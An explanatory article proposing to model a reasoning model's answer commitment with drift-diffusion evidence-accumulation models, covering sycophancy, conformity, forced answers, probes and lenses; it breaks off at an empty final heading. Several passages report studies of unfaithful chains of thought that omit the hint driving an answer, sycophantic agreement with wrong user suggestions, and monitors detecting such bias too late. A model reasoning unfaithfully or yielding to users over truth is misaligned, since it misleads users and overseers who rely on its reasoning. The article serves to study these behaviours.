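# Modeling when a reasoning model commits to its answer as evidence accumulation

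## Reasoning models, commitment and social pressure

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers. At some point in that chain, the answer settles. Psychologists face a similar problem with people, because they can observe only a person's choice and the time it took. They commonly use evidence-accumulation models, in which noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a bound, which fixes both the choice and its time. Such models might also describe when a reasoning model's answer settles and how the opinion of a user or a group biases it. As of December 2026, the ingredients exist in separate papers, but nobody appears to have published a fit of an evidence-accumulation model to token-by-token measurements of a reasoning model under social pressure. The idea is still a proposal, based on measurements that researchers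 mostly made for other purposes.

### How a reasoning model writes

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the question and whatever text already exists, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the probability of a whole text y, given an input x, as the product of these single steps:

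p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the same question produces the same text every time. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so one unlikely token near the beginning can change everything after it, including the answer. A trace is one sampled chain of thought. A researcher who asks the same question a hundred times gets a hundred traces and often more than one answer.

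In each run of the network, called a forward pass, every token starts as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the network in terms of it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate values are the model's activations, and anyone with the model's weights can record them at any layer and any token.

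An attention head can read from every earlier position, so the question, a user's remark inside it and the first line of reasoning are all still available at the thousandth token. A person watching a flickering display, by contrast, must keep some kind of running total because the earlier frames are gone. The source of noise also differs. Given identical text, the forward pass produces the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences, and chance enters when the software samples the token.

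*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning model. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company rewarded an existing language model for giving correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in separate tags. The reward did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. During training, the responses grew longer, accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent as the model returned to earlier steps. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the finished model's reasoning traces have a regular structure. The model defines the problem, breaks it down, reaches an interim solution and then re-examines that solution, often several times, before it answers. Many of the later passes repeat earlier reasoning, which the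 paper calls rumination.

OpenAI hid the chains of thought of its earlier reasoning model, o1. Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, so the token-level evidence comes largely from open models, many of them small. It may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

A reader can learn from the trace how the answer came about only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if some of that influence bypasses it. A common test adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain of thought has omitted a cause of the answer. The literature review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which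 models frequently did this, as well as work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one comparison in which reasoning models did substantially better than their non-reasoning counterparts. The only hint in that comparison was a user's opinion, which is the most relevant kind here.

### The moment an answer settles

Suppose a researcher asks a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey lasts 95 minutes. The options are A, 16:05; B, 16:15; C, 16:25; and D, 15:35. The model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then "The answer is B". The researcher then cuts the trace every 40 tokens and makes the model answer at once, a measurement called a forced answer.

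| Trace cut after | What the trace contains by then | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | nothing | C |
| 40 tokens | one hour added, giving 15:40 | B |
| 80 tokens | a slip: 40 + 35 = 65 minutes | A |
| 120 tokens | the sum corrected to 75, giving 16:15 | B |
| 160 tokens | the start of a check by another route | B |
| 200 tokens | the finished check | B |

B is the favoured answer at 40 tokens, loses the lead at 80 because of the slip, and leads again from 120 tokens on. The model writes the letter only after token 200. Commitment is the point after which the favoured answer no longer changes. In this trace, it falls somewhere between 80 and 120 tokens, since no measurement was taken between those points. The last 80 tokens read like deliberation, but they didn't change the favoured answer.

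This definition can only be applied in hindsight, because at token 120 an observer cannot yet know that B will survive the check. It also needs a precise rule, and researchers have used several. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) dates commitment to the first cut at which the forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut, so a single later error cancels an early success. By that rule, commitment came near the end of the trace, although the model could often give the right answer straight from the prompt. Because the rule requires correctness, a trace that keeps giving the same wrong answer counts as uncommitted.

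Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, track the model's eventual answer instead, right or wrong, and require the favoured answer to have a probability of about 88% or more against its rival. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict on the last line. The model's preference stabilised on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer could be read in the text, which happened after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. In one set of problems, eight traces settled on a wrong answer in this way. The responses followed short, rigid templates under greedy decoding, so the results show that the gap exists but are weak evidence of its size in a long trace.

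The pattern is less clear when models reason for longer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), models reasoning about which action to take typically committed around the middle of the trace, after switching preference six times on average. The median commitment point was 32% of the way through the trace for the shortest quarter of traces and 60% for the longest quarter. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that after committing, models often keep hedging and re-verifying while the probability of the final answer barely changes.

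*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines "commitment" as the probability that the answer the model would give at a given step is correct, and "drift" as the expected change in that probability. Both terms have different meanings here, and drift will mean the average change in accumulated evidence per unit of time.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two DeepSeek-R1 traces that differ in how early the final answer could be predicted from the model's activations. The predictions came from a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the eventual answer over 90% confidence before any reasoning, yet the model wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python code.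 The probe favoured an answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence climbed to 90% as the model considered each option. At the 38th step, the model considered how Python 3 differs, and the written answer and the probe's prediction changed together. A reader with only the text would have had trouble telling that the deliberation contributed to the answer only in the second case.

### Sycophancy and conformity

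Social pressure here means information added to a question about what a user, an authority or a group thinks or wants. Sycophancy means that the model gives up an answer it would otherwise give and agrees with the user instead. The term describes how the model's answers change when the user's opinion is added, and doesn't imply a motive.

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, give an example in which a user asks which geological events occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user, who has mentioned that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, suggests "tidal waves and sedimentation". In its reasoning trace, the model at first favours the right answer, then cites the village and leans towards the user's suggestion. To check that a model could answer alone, Duszenko and colleagues had asked it each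 question ten times with no conversation or suggestion, and kept only the questions it got right more than half the time. This threshold is lenient, because a model that is right six times in ten will sometimes be wrong even without the suggestion. The fair comparison is therefore between its error rates with and without the suggestion.

The conversation leading up to the question also matters. Duszenko and colleagues note that a bare "I think it's X" does not reliably produce sycophancy in a single exchange, so they built up personal stakes over several turns. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. A full wrong justification, taken from a mistake another strong model had made on the same exercise, was far more disruptive than the other two. But the drop in accuracy does not show how much of the effect came from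 the argument itself and how much from social pressure.

Conformity, the counterpart for groups, is a change in behaviour or beliefs as a result of "real or imagined group pressure", a definition that *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) takes from social psychology. In the classic demonstration, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch seated one real participant among actors who gave the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants conformed about 32% of the time, and a single ally who gave the right answer cut that to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard later distinguished informational influence, where people treat others' answers as clues to the truth, from normative influence, where they go along to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. To test for normative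 influence, Bito and colleagues had models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple, a choice with no right answer. Four of six models conformed more when told that the ballot carried their names.

Recent frontier models also conform to social pressure, within limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Each model filled a blank in a sentence a hundred times alone and a hundred times after seeing the answers of invented participants. When the participants chose a word that the model sometimes produced alone, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 with ten. When they chose a word far in meaning from the model's favourite, that word's share hardly changed. Pressure had the most effect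 when the model was already divided between answers, which is consistent with the model weighing the group's opinion along with other evidence.

It is unclear how much of this is social. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open models answer a question, then inserted six lines asserting a wrong option and asked again. When the lines had no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered persons lowered the figure to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Experiments on social pressure therefore need a control that presents the same answer without a speaker, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of repetition for deference.

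### Where the pressure acts

A user's opinion could enter an evidence-accumulation model in three places. In the train example, the user might add, "I think it's 16:05." The remark may shift the starting point, so that a forced answer before any reasoning gives A and the arithmetic has to overcome that lead. It may change the drift, so that the model starts out neutral but every stretch of reasoning leans a little towards A. Or it may lower the bound for the user's answer, so that when the model makes its slip at token 80 and arrives at 16:05, it stops without the check that would have caught the error. All three lead to the same wrong answer but differ in the path and the time taken, and evidence-accumulation models help to tell such differences apart in human choices. The question is whether they can do the same for a reasoning model, and whether its traces resemble accumulation closely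 enough for the results to mean anything.

When a model commits matters to anyone trying to catch a biased answer before a user sees it. Boppana and colleagues gave partial traces to a second language model acting as a monitor. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, the monitor recognised the coming answer much later than probes or forced answers did, so a reader of the text alone may notice a bias only after it has settled. The gap was smaller on harder, graduate-level science questions. Late detection is a problem because reasoning after commitment, by definition, does not correct the answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about images, found that in 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option ranked first by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there.

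The remedy would also depend on how the opinion affects the model. If it shifts the starting point, the shift is in principle detectable before the first token of reasoning, and removing the opinion from the prompt might be enough. If it biases the drift, finding no bias at the start doesn't rule it out later, so a monitor has to follow the trace and intervene before the model commits. If it lowers the bound, the model needs to check more before answering. Asking for longer reasoning would be sensible in that last case, but with a biased drift it could push the model further toward the wrong answer, since each additional step is biased in the same direction.

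## How evidence-accumulation models turn evidence into a choice and a time

Starting point, drift and bound have exact meanings in the drift-diffusion model, the most widely used evidence-accumulation model. The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two answers. For the train question, suppose these are 16:15, which is right, and 16:05. A number, *x*, represents the net evidence. It starts between a lower bound at 0 and an upper bound at *a*, rises with evidence for 16:15 and falls with evidence for 16:05. The choice is 16:15 if *x* reaches *a* first and 16:05 if it reaches 0 first. The decision time is when *x* reaches either bound.

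### The equation and its parameters

Between the bounds, x changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW

In a short interval dt, x moves by a fixed amount, v dt, plus a random amount, s dW, where v is the drift, s sets the size of the noise, and dW is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. A simulation with v = 0.5, s = 1 and steps of 0.01 time units adds 0.005 at every step, plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. That standard deviation is twenty times the drift's contribution, so only about 52% of the steps go up. The drift matters more over longer stretches because its contribution grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise typically grows with the square root of time.

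The starting point, z, is a fraction of the distance between the bounds, so x begins at za, and z = 0.5 is an unbiased start. A person's response time also includes non-decision time, which covers seeing the display and pressing a key. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) had students judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Responses took 550 to 660 milliseconds on average, of which the fitted non-decision time was 418. In a reasoning model, the counterpart might be tokens with no bearing on the choice, such as a restatement of the question.

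The probability P that x reaches the upper bound first, and the mean decision time, are

P = (1 − e^(−2vza/s²)) / (1 − e^(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = a(P − z) / v

With no drift, P equals z and the mean time is z(1 − z)a²/s². *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives these results in another notation, along with formulas for the spread of times. When v is not zero, the formula for the mean time follows from the average change in x. Since x starts at za and ends at a with probability P and otherwise at 0, its average final position is aP and its average gain is a(P − z). The noise averages out to zero, so this gain comes from the drift, and dividing it by v gives the mean time.

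The baseline has s = 1, a = 2, v = 0.5 and an unbiased start. With these settings, 16:15 is chosen in about 73% of runs, and a decision takes 0.92 time units on average, or 92 tokens if one unit stands for 100 tokens. The standard deviation is 0.74 units, nearly as large as the mean. The distribution of times has a long right tail because times can't be negative, but noise can keep x between the bounds for a long time. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

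| Change from the baseline | 16:15 wins | Mean time | Mean time when 16:15 wins | Mean time when 16:05 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| a doubled to 4 | 88% | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| v doubled to 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Start moved down to z = 0.25 | 46% | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| v lowered to −0.09 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower bound raised from 0 to 0.57 | 46% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

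Doubling the distance between the bounds raises accuracy from 73% to 88%, but the decision takes more than three times as long. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. When the bounds are further apart, noise is less likely to carry x to the wrong one, but x takes longer to reach either. The standard deviation of the decision time also triples, to 2.34. Doubling the drift instead gives the same 88% accuracy in less time than the baseline. Because both changes have the same effect on accuracy, a researcher who recorded only the choices could not tell stronger evidence (higher drift) from greater caution (wider bounds).

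Decision times also help distinguish the three kinds of bias. A lower start, a slightly negative drift and a nearer bound for 16:05 each cut the share of 16:15 to 46%. With the lower start, 16:05 wins faster than 16:15. With the negative drift, both take equally long. With the nearer bound, both come sooner than in the baseline. The full spread of times also helps distinguish weaker drift from wider bounds. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, weaker drift typically delays the slow end of the distribution (the 90th percentile) about four times as much as the fast end (the 10th), while wider bounds delay it about twice as much.

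Nobody observes x in a person, so its unit is arbitrary, and doubling v, s and a together changes no prediction. Psychologists therefore fix one of them, usually the noise s, and estimate the others relative to it. With a language model, a researcher could measure a candidate for x directly and estimate the noise too.

### Why log-odds are a candidate for the evidence

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed the sequential probability ratio test, a procedure for deciding between two hypotheses as data arrive. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and a tester wants to know which. A head is 1.5 times as likely with the 60% coin as with the 40% coin, so each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5 and each tail divides it by the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, each head adds 0.41 and each tail subtracts it. The tester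 keeps a running total, called the log-likelihood ratio, and stops when it reaches a set level in either direction.

If the tester stops at a lead of five heads or five tails, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the verdict is right 88% of the time. Reaching that lead takes 19 flips on average. A tester who fixed the number of flips in advance would need about 35 for the same accuracy, because many of them would come after the evidence was strong enough to decide. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one.

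This stepwise walk turns into drift-diffusion as observations come more often and each carries less information (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*). The diffusion model is therefore also the fastest way to reach a given accuracy, as long as the strength of the evidence stays the same. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, map the starting point to what the decider believed beforehand, the drift to the average log-likelihood ratio that each observation adds, and the distance between the bounds to the certainty required.

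In the baseline example the match is exact. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, and zero means no preference. With an unbiased start, the log-odds in favour of 16:15 are 2v/s² times the distance of x from the midpoint. In the baseline, 2v/s² is 1, so the log-odds equal that distance. The bounds at 0 and 2 are therefore at log-odds of −1 and +1, and the process stops when one answer has a probability of 73%, which is also its accuracy. With bounds at 0 and 4, it stops at log-odds of −2 or +2, and the probability and accuracy are both 88%.

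A forced answer or a probe can supply a probability for each answer at any point in a trace, and these probabilities can be converted to log-odds. Evidence adds up in log-odds but not in probabilities. One unit of log-odds raises 50% to 73%, and the next raises 73% to 88%. But a language model's answer log-odds aren't necessarily a log-likelihood ratio. In Wald's test, verdicts reached at 88% are right 88% of the time, provided the tester has the right probabilities for the coins. Answers to which a language model gives 88% may be right much more or less often. The path of the log-odds can also be checked, because when x is a true log-likelihood ratio, as in the baseline, the noise variance per unit of time is twice the drift. A measured path could break this rule and still drift towards a bound. The diffusion equation might then describe the path without showing that the model weighs evidence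 correctly.

Forced answers also have a counterpart in experiments with people, the response-signal task, in which participants must answer within 200 to 300 milliseconds of a signal that arrives at an unpredictable moment. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes the answers as a mixture. If x has already reached a bound, the participant reports the finished decision. Otherwise, the participant either uses the partial evidence or guesses, and fits of the diffusion model could not distinguish between the two. The same problem could arise when a reasoning model is forced to answer, since it has to name an option even if it would have gone on reasoning.

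### Variants

With an unbiased start and fixed parameters, right and wrong answers take equally long on average, but in human data the times almost always differ. The standard solution is to let the parameters vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon give an example with two drifts. Decisions with the stronger drift take 400 milliseconds and are wrong 5% of the time, while those with the weaker drift take 600 milliseconds and are wrong 20% of the time. If both drifts are equally common, four-fifths of the errors come from the weaker one, so errors take 560 milliseconds on average and correct answers about 490. Variation in the starting point instead makes errors faster than correct answers, because most errors then come from trials that started near the wrong bound.

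The same arithmetic applies to reasoning models. If a researcher pools easy and hard questions, wrong answers will tend to follow longer traces, even if trace length is unrelated to accuracy on any single question.

Slow errors can also come from bounds that move towards each other over time, so that late decisions need less evidence. If the bounds start at log-odds of ±2 and later fall to ±1, decisions are right 88% of the time at the start but only 73% at the later point. Falling bounds suit a decider who faces a deadline or doesn't know how hard the question is, since waiting for strong evidence on a hopeless question wastes time. An urgency signal, which multiplies the evidence by a factor that grows with time, has much the same effect. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that applied accumulation models to people's behaviour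 in traffic. Falling bounds improved the fit in some but not in others.

Evidence may also fade. Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, proposed the leaky competing accumulator, in which each answer has its own running total, y. In the simplified form that Bogacz and colleagues analyse, the totals change according to

dy₁ = (I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂) dt + c dW₁

dy₂ = (I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁) dt + c dW₂

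I₁ and I₂ are the rates at which evidence for the two answers arrives, k is the leak, w is the strength with which each total suppresses the other, and c is the size of the noise. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the lead, y₁ − y₂, changes by (w − k) times its own size, plus a constant drift and noise. If leak and suppression are equal, the (w − k) term is zero and the lead follows the drift-diffusion equation. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades, late evidence counts for more, and the lead tends to level off, perhaps well short of the bound. If suppression is stronger, an early lead reinforces itself and early evidence counts for more. With this variant, we can therefore also test whether a slip of the same size does more damage near the beginning or the end of a reasoning trace.

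The train question has four options, but a single x between two bounds cannot represent C and D. A race model gives each answer its own accumulator, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) presents the simplest version, the linear ballistic accumulator, which has no noise within a trial. Each total rises in a straight line, and only the starting points and rates vary randomly from trial to trial. This simplification allows exact formulas for any number of answers. Researchers also use race models in which each accumulator follows a noisy diffusion.

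Bogacz and colleagues show that a race between fully independent accumulators cannot be reduced to the drift-diffusion model and does not achieve that model's optimal speed. Independent accumulators also fit a language model poorly, because its answer probabilities sum to one: when the probability of 16:15 rises, the probability of some other answer must fall. A rule that compares the leading answer with the runner-up suits such data better. Krajbich (2026) notes in *The Drift Diffusion Model* that this rule is close to optimal when accuracy is very high, but that research on choices with many options is limited.

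### Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists trust the diffusion model mainly because it has to fit choices and response times together. In Ratcliff and McKoon's dot experiments, each manipulation changed mainly the parameter it was expected to change. In the first experiment, between 5% and 50% of the dots moved together, and students' accuracy ranged from 58% to 94%. The model fitted all six levels of difficulty with only the drift changing. When other students alternated between answering quickly and accurately, the fitted bounds were about 40% further apart under the accuracy instruction, and no other parameter had to change.

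In the final experiment, the students knew that 75% of the displays in a block would show motion in one direction. This could have biased their choices by moving the starting point or by tilting the drift toward that direction. The fastest responses came up to 100 milliseconds sooner for the common direction, as expected if the starting point had shifted, and the fitted starting point was about a third of the way from that direction's bound to the other. Letting the drift shift as well hardly improved the fit. The experiment used the spread of response times to find where a bias entered, and anyone modelling a biased reasoning trace would want to do the same.

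Recordings from monkeys also support accumulation to a bound. In a similar task, neurons that control eye movements fired faster and faster as a monkey watched the dots. Their activity rose more steeply when more dots moved together, and it reached about the same level just before each decision, whatever the difficulty. However, neuroscientists still dispute whether activity in single neurons climbs gradually or jumps in steps, and Howard and colleagues cite evidence that animals can make such decisions without the best-studied of these brain areas. The monkeys' response times in one well-known dataset also had a nearly symmetrical spread, which a constant drift and fixed bounds don't produce. In the traffic studies that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds of models.

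### What the model takes for granted

All the laboratory tasks above are fast. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to two-choice decisions that a person makes in a single stage, with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. They give reasoning tasks as an example of what the model may not cover. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, suggest that much longer decisions probably consist of several attempts. This is a serious objection to fitting one accumulator to a whole chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly re-examines its interim answers, which looks more like a series of attempts than one long accumulation.

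In the equation, past evidence also affects the outcome only through the current total, x, which does not fade unless a leak is added. A language model, however, can look back at every earlier token. Two traces with equal log-odds at token 120 may contain different text, for instance if one includes an error that the model has not yet corrected. Their chances of ending at a given answer then differ, although the accumulator treats them as identical.

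The increments must also be roughly independent. In the coin example, each flip is new information, and a tester who recorded the same flip five times would become certain without new evidence. Much of a chain of thought repeats earlier reasoning, so its sentences are not independent in the way separate flips are. Corrections violate independence in the opposite direction, because a large step one way makes a large step the other way more likely. In the train example, the slip at token 80 pushes the preference towards 16:05 and the correction pushes it back.

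The bound is absorbing, which means that once x touches it, the decision is over and x can't come back. A reasoning model keeps writing, and its preference can pass any level a researcher chooses and still reverse. Zhang and colleagues dated commitment in Qwen3-4B using a level of about 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, the same as the bounds in the example with a = 4. But they applied this level to finished traces, and crossing it did not stop the model from writing. Commitment depends on the last time the log-odds cross zero, which can be identified only in hindsight, while the decision time in the diffusion model is the first time x reaches a bound, which is known at once. The two coincide only if something in the reasoning model keeps the preference from reversing once it reaches a certain strength.

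## Measuring which answer the model favours at each token

Fitting the drift-diffusion equation to a trace requires values of x at many points along it, which several readouts could supply. Forced answers and scored continuations use the model's probabilities for possible next text, while probes and lenses use its activations. Researchers built all of these readouts for other purposes, and some of their errors could be mistaken for a starting point, a drift or a bound.

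### Forced answers

To force an answer, researchers cut a copy of the reasoning trace and add a short forcing text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer. They run the model on the question, the cut trace and the forcing text, and record the probability of each answer letter as the next token. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues used a forcing text that closed the reasoning and included the start of the answer format, up to the quotation mark before the letter. Because the original trace stays intact, researchers can measure it at as many points as they like, whereas a forced response from a person ends the trial.

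Researchers often rescale the answer letters' probabilities to sum to 100%, which can hide how unlikely the model was to answer at that point. Suppose the next token has a 0.3% chance of being B, a 0.1% chance of being A, and a 99.6% chance of not being an answer. After rescaling, B has 75% and log-odds of 1.1 over A, even though the model had only a 0.4% chance of answering next. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, therefore also recorded the probability of non-answers. In their Qwen3 models, this was highest early in the trace, so early readings from those models rest on a smaller share of the total probability than late ones.

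Ballon and colleagues cut the traces of three Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the forced answers rose from 31–42% without any reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. To test whether the content of the reasoning was responsible, they replaced it with other text of the same length. Across GPQA Diamond and a larger question set, the original traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens changed it by at most about 4 points in either direction, and the original tokens in random order raised it by at most 11. The effect of a trace from a different question ranged from a 3-point gain to an 18-point loss. Because irrelevant text can also change a forced answer, a change in the readout after some added text does not by itself show that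 the text contained evidence.

Cutting the trace at every tenth of its length is also coarse. In a 5,000-token trace, the cuts are 500 tokens apart, so a preference that reverses and returns between two cuts goes undetected. Boppana and colleagues cut at paragraph breaks, which is finer but still far from measuring at every token.

### Scored continuations

Zhang and colleagues did measure at every token, and they scored whole phrases instead of single letters. After a partial trace r, the score S(y | r) of a phrase y is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that phrase next, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Several phrases can express the same answer, so Zhang and colleagues drew up a list for each answer, added up the probabilities of the phrases on it and took the logarithm of the sum. For a yes-or-no question, the readout is the difference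 between the two results:

δ(r) = S(yes | r) − S(no | r)

If the phrases for yes have a total probability of 0.8% and those for no 0.1%, δ is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.1, and yes has a rescaled probability of 89%. The calculation needs no training or sampled text, and δ is in log-odds. But each additional token in a phrase can only lower its score, so using a longer phrase for one answer than for the other would bias δ toward the answer with the shorter phrase.

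Under their rule, the model has committed once δ is at least 2 in favour of its eventual answer and does not change sign before a program can read the answer in the text. On average, commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the readable answer, but this lead depends heavily on the template. When they repeated the experiment with tighter control of the output format, the average lead was 3.5 to 4.7 tokens in three conditions and 13.7 in the fourth. In the main template, the line before the verdict states whether the sum is even or odd, so a person could infer the verdict slightly before the program could read it. Part of the lead is therefore the time it takes to write the last line.

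When choosing the larger of two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time, but the sign of δ just before it answered matched its answer every time.

A bound has to work while the trace is still running, and Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that does. It stopped at the first token where δ was at least 2 in either direction and the last three available signs agreed. On the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the favoured verdict at that point matched the final one only 51–52% of the time. The rule stopped, on average, less than one token into the response, before the model had added any numbers. If δ were a log-likelihood ratio at that point, a margin of 2 would mean 88% confidence, so the match rate of about half shows that it isn't one. Zhang and colleagues also tuned rules on some traces and tested them on others, where they matched the final verdict 89–100% of the time. However,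 these rules also waited until the response was at least 35–75% complete, which is easy to judge in a fixed template but impossible in an open-ended chain of thought.

### Linear and attention probes

A linear probe takes in the activations at one layer and one token, a vector h. For each answer k it computes a score,

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ come from training on traces whose final answers are known. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. An attention probe takes in the vectors of all tokens up to the cut. In a simple version, a learned vector q determines how much each token counts:

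αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

scoreₖ = Σᵢ αᵢ (wₖ · hᵢ)

Boppana and colleagues trained linear and attention probes on DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions with four options each. Averaged over all positions in held-out traces, the best linear probe predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, little better than guessing, while the best attention probe did so 87.98% of the time. An attention probe of the same design trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the successful probe's accuracy came from information already in the activations and not from computing the answers itself.

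This result counts against the most literal version of the accumulator, in which every token's activations contain an up-to-date total in the same form. Instead, the information is at particular tokens, and the model's attention heads can retrieve it when needed. A total might still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Zhang and colleagues had much more success with single tokens. Their linear readouts of Qwen3-4B's activations at the current token correlated with δ at 0.93 to 0.96. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues predicted the model's present preference within a short template, whereas Boppana and colleagues predicted the final answer from any point in a long trace. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the readouts on other versions of the task and applied them to a prompt with different wording and line labels, the correlation fell to about 0.4.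 Training on all versions together restored it, while rescaling the activations did not. The model apparently stores the same preference in different directions under different prompts.

This matters for any study of social pressure, because adding a user's opinion also changes the prompt. If a probe trained on neutral questions gives different readings when the opinion is added, the model's preference might have changed, or the probe might have become less accurate. Training the probe on both kinds of prompt and checking its accuracy on each would help distinguish between these explanations.

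Attention probes can also distort the shape of the path, because their output is a weighted average over earlier tokens. If all tokens had equal weight, the thousandth would contribute only a thousandth of the total, and a sudden change in the model's preference would look like a gradual rise. Learned weights are far from equal, which reduces this problem, but it also means that a jump in the readout could reflect either the weight of one token or a change in preference.

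### Lenses

The logit lens takes the activation vector at a given token from an earlier layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) interprets the result as the token the model would produce if it had to decode from that layer. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this method treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing. The tuned lens corrects for them with a map learned separately for each layer.

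The newer Jacobian lens replaces the learned map with an average effect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives its output as

softmax(W N(J h))

where h is the vector at the chosen layer, N is the final normalisation and W the final matrix. J is a matrix that describes how a small change in h alters the last layer's activations at the same and later tokens, averaged over many texts. The Jacobian lens can therefore pick up words that the model may use later as well as the one it is about to write. It still works one token at a time, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in late layers its vectors collapse towards the model's output and become uninformative.

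A lens can be read at every token, but in the middle of a sentence the next token is usually not an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step in nine models and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B used a standard inequality to derive that an expression is at least 16. The answer's probability under the lens was 0.00 after that step, when most of the reasoning was done, and 1.00 after the next, in which the model wrote that the minimum value was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for mathematical derivations the lens may measure commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

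They checked the logit lens against two other methods. A tuned lens agreed with it on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and task. But both lenses read activations as next-token predictions and could miss the same things, so this agreement is limited reassurance. The other method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. In mid-depth layers, Patchscopes detected the correct answer when the logit lens missed it at about 24% of all steps. The reverse almost never happened. Lenses are probably better suited to studying how an answer forms across the layers at a forced-answer position than to following it through a trace.

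### Three readouts on the same traces

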